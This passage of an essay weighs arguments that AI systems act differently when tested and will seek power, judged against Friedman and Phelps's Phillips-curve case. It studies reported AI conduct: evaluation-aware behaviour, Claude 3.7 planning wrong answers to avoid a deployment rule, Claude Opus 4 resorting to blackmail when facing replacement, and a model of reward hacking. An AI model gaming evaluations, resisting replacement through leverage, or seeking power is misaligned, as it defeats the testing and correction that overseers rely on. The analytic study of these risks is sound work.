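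The result applies only to evidence from outward behaviour. Santos-Grueiro does not conclude that testing is useless, since a test can still expose a fault. He describes a small language model trained to comply perfectly when a prompt openly signals an evaluation, and less reliably when the signal is only implied. This proves that such systems can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them.

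### Evidence from current systems

The premise that AI systems can recognise tests has good support. In one case reproduced by Kovařík and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 first planned to give wrong answers to avoid failing a deployment rule, then reasoned that it was probably facing a test of ethics and answered correctly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which models were good at distinguishing evaluations from real conversations.

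But AI systems were still imperfect at this in 2025. Kovařík and colleagues describe the systems' scores on tests of situational awareness (how well a system understands its own circumstances) as more than trivial but not particularly impressive. They expect the scores to improve steadily.

The premise about aims has weaker support. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers reported impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

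Summerfield and his co-authors see similar faults in the AI studies, which often lack control conditions and a clear theory of what would count as scheming. In one well-known experiment, the researchers told the model that it should achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered, so its later misbehaviour is weak evidence of what it would have done without that instruction. Summerfield and his co-authors still accept that scheming is possible in theory, and they want better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

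### The six features applied to AI

A broader argument is that capable AI systems will seek power. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, more computing power and no risk of being switched off, so a system that plans well will try to obtain these things, at people's expense if necessary. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* divides the argument into three steps: developers build superhuman systems that pursue goals, those goals are bad for people, and the systems are able to act on them.

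The six features that made Friedman and Phelps's argument credible in advance can be used to judge both AI arguments. They come from a single case in economics, so they may leave out something that matters for AI.

| Feature | Test-behaviour argument | Power-seeking argument |
|---|---|---|
| A secure premise about what the agent wants | Weak, but the argument needs little | Weak, and the argument needs a lot |
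| No costly mistake repeated for ever | Plausible, for testers as well as systems | Plausible, for people as well as systems |
| An explanation of reassuring data | Yes | Yes, but a loose one |
| Support from unusual cases | Several | Mostly from people and organisations |
| A verbal and a mathematical derivation | Yes | In part |
| A claim that events could refute | Yes, if researchers can observe real use | Difficult before the event |

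Friedman and Phelps could be nearly certain that people care about what their wages buy, but nobody can be as sure what an AI system's behaviour is aimed at. This uncertainty is less of a problem for the test-behaviour argument, because Santos-Grueiro's result also covers a system that has no hidden aim but works differently on inputs resembling a test. The power-seeking argument requires the system to have aims that reach well into the future and include nothing that rules out taking control.

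AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* gives a reason to doubt this. Language models learn by imitating human writing, so their goals may roughly resemble human ones. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu objects to equating intelligence with the autonomous pursuit of goals, which even plants and insects show. If he is right, a more intelligent system need not be more single-minded.

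The premise that mistakes get corrected applies to both AI systems and their testers. A capable system probably won't keep missing a difference between testing and real use that it could exploit, but testers also learn from their mistakes. Antivirus companies, for example, set up decoy computers to catch viruses, virus writers program their viruses to avoid them, and the companies then build more realistic decoys. In Friedman's example, the public was clearly the side that would stop being fooled, because the central bank was relying on the public's error, but in AI testing either side could fall behind.

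Both AI arguments explain why present data look reassuring. In one, a misaligned system passes tests because it recognises them, and in the other, a system doesn't seek power because it is too weak to gain it. Friedman went further in his footnote 5, saying which countries should have a stable Phillips curve and which should not. Researchers can check the test-behaviour argument in a similar way, by varying how obvious a test is and seeing whether behaviour changes. The power-seeking argument is harder to check, because no one knows how capable a system would have to be before it tried to gain power.

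The test-behaviour argument also has an example similar to Friedman's Brazil. Kovařík and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers bred digital organisms and tried to remove the fast-copying ones by measuring their copying speed during certain episodes. The organisms evolved to copy quickly except in those episodes. They had no understanding of the test, so selection alone can produce the behaviour. For power-seeking, the clearest examples are people, companies and states, which differ from AI systems in many ways.

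The test-behaviour argument has two mathematical versions, one game-theoretic and one statistical, which support each other, though both assume that systems can detect tests. Summerfield and colleagues also cite a formal result for power-seeking, which shows that gaining power raises a system's expected reward when averaged over all possible reward functions. But training does not make all possible goals equally likely, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

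### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen has complained that verbal arguments about advanced AI lack the discipline of economics. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection favours AIs over humans, and put the chance of doom above 80 per cent. Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) that he would find "an actual model very useful". He admitted that many of his own papers were strings of verbal arguments, but thought a claim this extreme needed more.

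Cowen proposed adding selection and incentives to the model. People keep and recommend the AIs that please them, so for a while selection favours pleasing ones. People can also give AIs contracts that reward good work, as employers do with staff. He doubted that the outlook would be so bleak in a model with both.

A month later, Tyler Cowen told the podcast EconTalk that in twenty years of discussion about AI risk "there isn't a single model done". The forum thread *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes him contrasting this with COVID and climate change, where anyone can look at the models and test them against data. One person in the thread replied that modelling such an uncertain technology would be a "pretense of knowledge". Another pointed to a report by Joe Carlsmith, which multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps.

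A defender in another copy of the thread asked what model could have shown, ten million years ago, that the descendants of chimpanzees would threaten those of ground sloths. No trend in the data suggested this, and the sloths were stronger. The example shows that a warning can be true without data to support it, but it doesn't help distinguish true warnings from false ones.

Economists and others have since built models. *A basic economics style model of AI existential risk* was a direct response to Cowen. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) weighs faster growth against the chance of extinction, but he takes that chance as given, so his model cannot show whether the danger is real.

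*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) comes closer to what Cowen asked for. It adapts a 1991 model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which employees neglect the parts of a job that their employer cannot measure. Suppose an answer's friendliness and accuracy matter equally, but raters can judge only friendliness. An AI system has 10 units of effort to divide between them, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. If the system gives half its weight to the ratings and half to what people really want, it effectively gives friendliness a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 0.5.

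| | Effort on friendliness | Effort on accuracy | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| What the system does | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |

Ratings go up while the answers get worse, in line with Goodhart's law. Wang and Huang cite a 1953 essay by Friedman to justify treating a system as if it maximised something. In that essay, Friedman defended models on the basis of how well they predict rather than how realistic they are.

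The model makes its assumptions easy to inspect, as Cowen intended, and shows how much its conclusions depend on them. The distortion follows if the system gives any weight to the ratings, and the size of that weight has to be found by observation. The power-seeking argument depends most on the step from gaming a measure to attacking the people who measure, and that step remains a conjecture in their paper.

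Friedman's address had no equations either, so a lack of mathematics does not by itself discredit an argument. But his critics could examine Phelps's equations, and they soon agreed which number was in dispute: the coefficient on expected inflation. Wang and Huang's weight on ratings could be the equivalent number for reward hacking, but the power-seeking argument still has none.

### Could events refute the arguments?

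In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that predictions of AI catastrophe cannot be tested. They also object that no standard text sets out the case for critics to answer. In 1968, a critic could go through Friedman's and Phelps's papers line by line.

Some defenders of these arguments strengthen the charge against them. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* accepts that language models lack the features that worry its author, and concludes that such models will not lead to AGI, meaning AI with general human-level ability. That may be correct, but anyone who holds this view cannot treat the behaviour of today's systems, good or bad, as evidence about whether AGI will be dangerous.

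Kovařík and colleagues argue instead that systems have begun to show behaviour that thought experiments had predicted. Their example is Claude Opus 4, which resorted to blackmail in 84 per cent of runs of a scenario in which it expected to be replaced. The scenario was fictional, and its designers had supplied the compromising secret used for the blackmail. Kovařík and colleagues add that the result does not make thought experiments an accurate method of prediction. They argue against waiting for more evidence, because people might not notice scheming when it happened and remedies take time to develop.

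Verbal arguments about advanced AI have had failures as well as successes. AI Frontiers notes that leading theorists of the early 2000s did not expect advanced AI to seem as human as it does. People can also draw different conclusions from the same incident. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) takes recent cases of AI agents hacking companies seriously, but doubts that they are early steps towards machines overthrowing governments, because seizing military power is much harder than hacking a company.

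Cowen also proposes a financial test in *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, 2026). He suggests that people worried about AI spend 5,000 or 10,000 dollars a year on put options, which pay off if share prices fall. He argues that most disasters would cause alarm well before everyone died, so the owners could collect in time. Yglesias replies in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026) that people worried about AI have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. That advice is consistent with their view, since AI would have to become very capable before it became dangerous. The bet also depends on timing, and the power-seeking argument gives no timeline. Friedman's address gave no dates either, so it would have been no better a guide to trading in 1967.

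### Known people and unknown systems

The two cases differ most in what the arguments are about. Friedman and Phelps reasoned about workers and employers. Economists had recorded for generations how these groups responded to prices, including under very high inflation, and readers could ask what they themselves would do if prices rose by 75 per cent a year. The AI arguments concern systems whose aims are uncertain, and the arguments about power-seeking mostly concern systems that do not exist yet.

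Developers can change how they build an AI system, so a danger that follows from one training method may disappear under another, or a new one may appear. Nobody had that kind of control over how American workers responded to inflation. However, researchers can copy an AI system and run it thousands of times, changing one condition at a time, while economists in 1968 had only one American economy and had to wait for more data.

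In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk from AI seldom disagreed about current facts, and disagreed mainly about what causes what and about forecasts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree about the present state of the technology and agree that human extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

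Solow and Friedman's supporters also disagreed about a cause, namely how far expected inflation raises wages. Years of higher inflation could settle most of that dispute, and a wrong answer would mean some extra inflation or some lost jobs. If Yampolskiy is right that there is no second chance, waiting for the equivalent evidence about AI could do far more harm. The economist Roger Myerson, in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls all current predictions of AI's social impact "informed speculation" and argues that the countries that adopt the technology first most need to be cautious.
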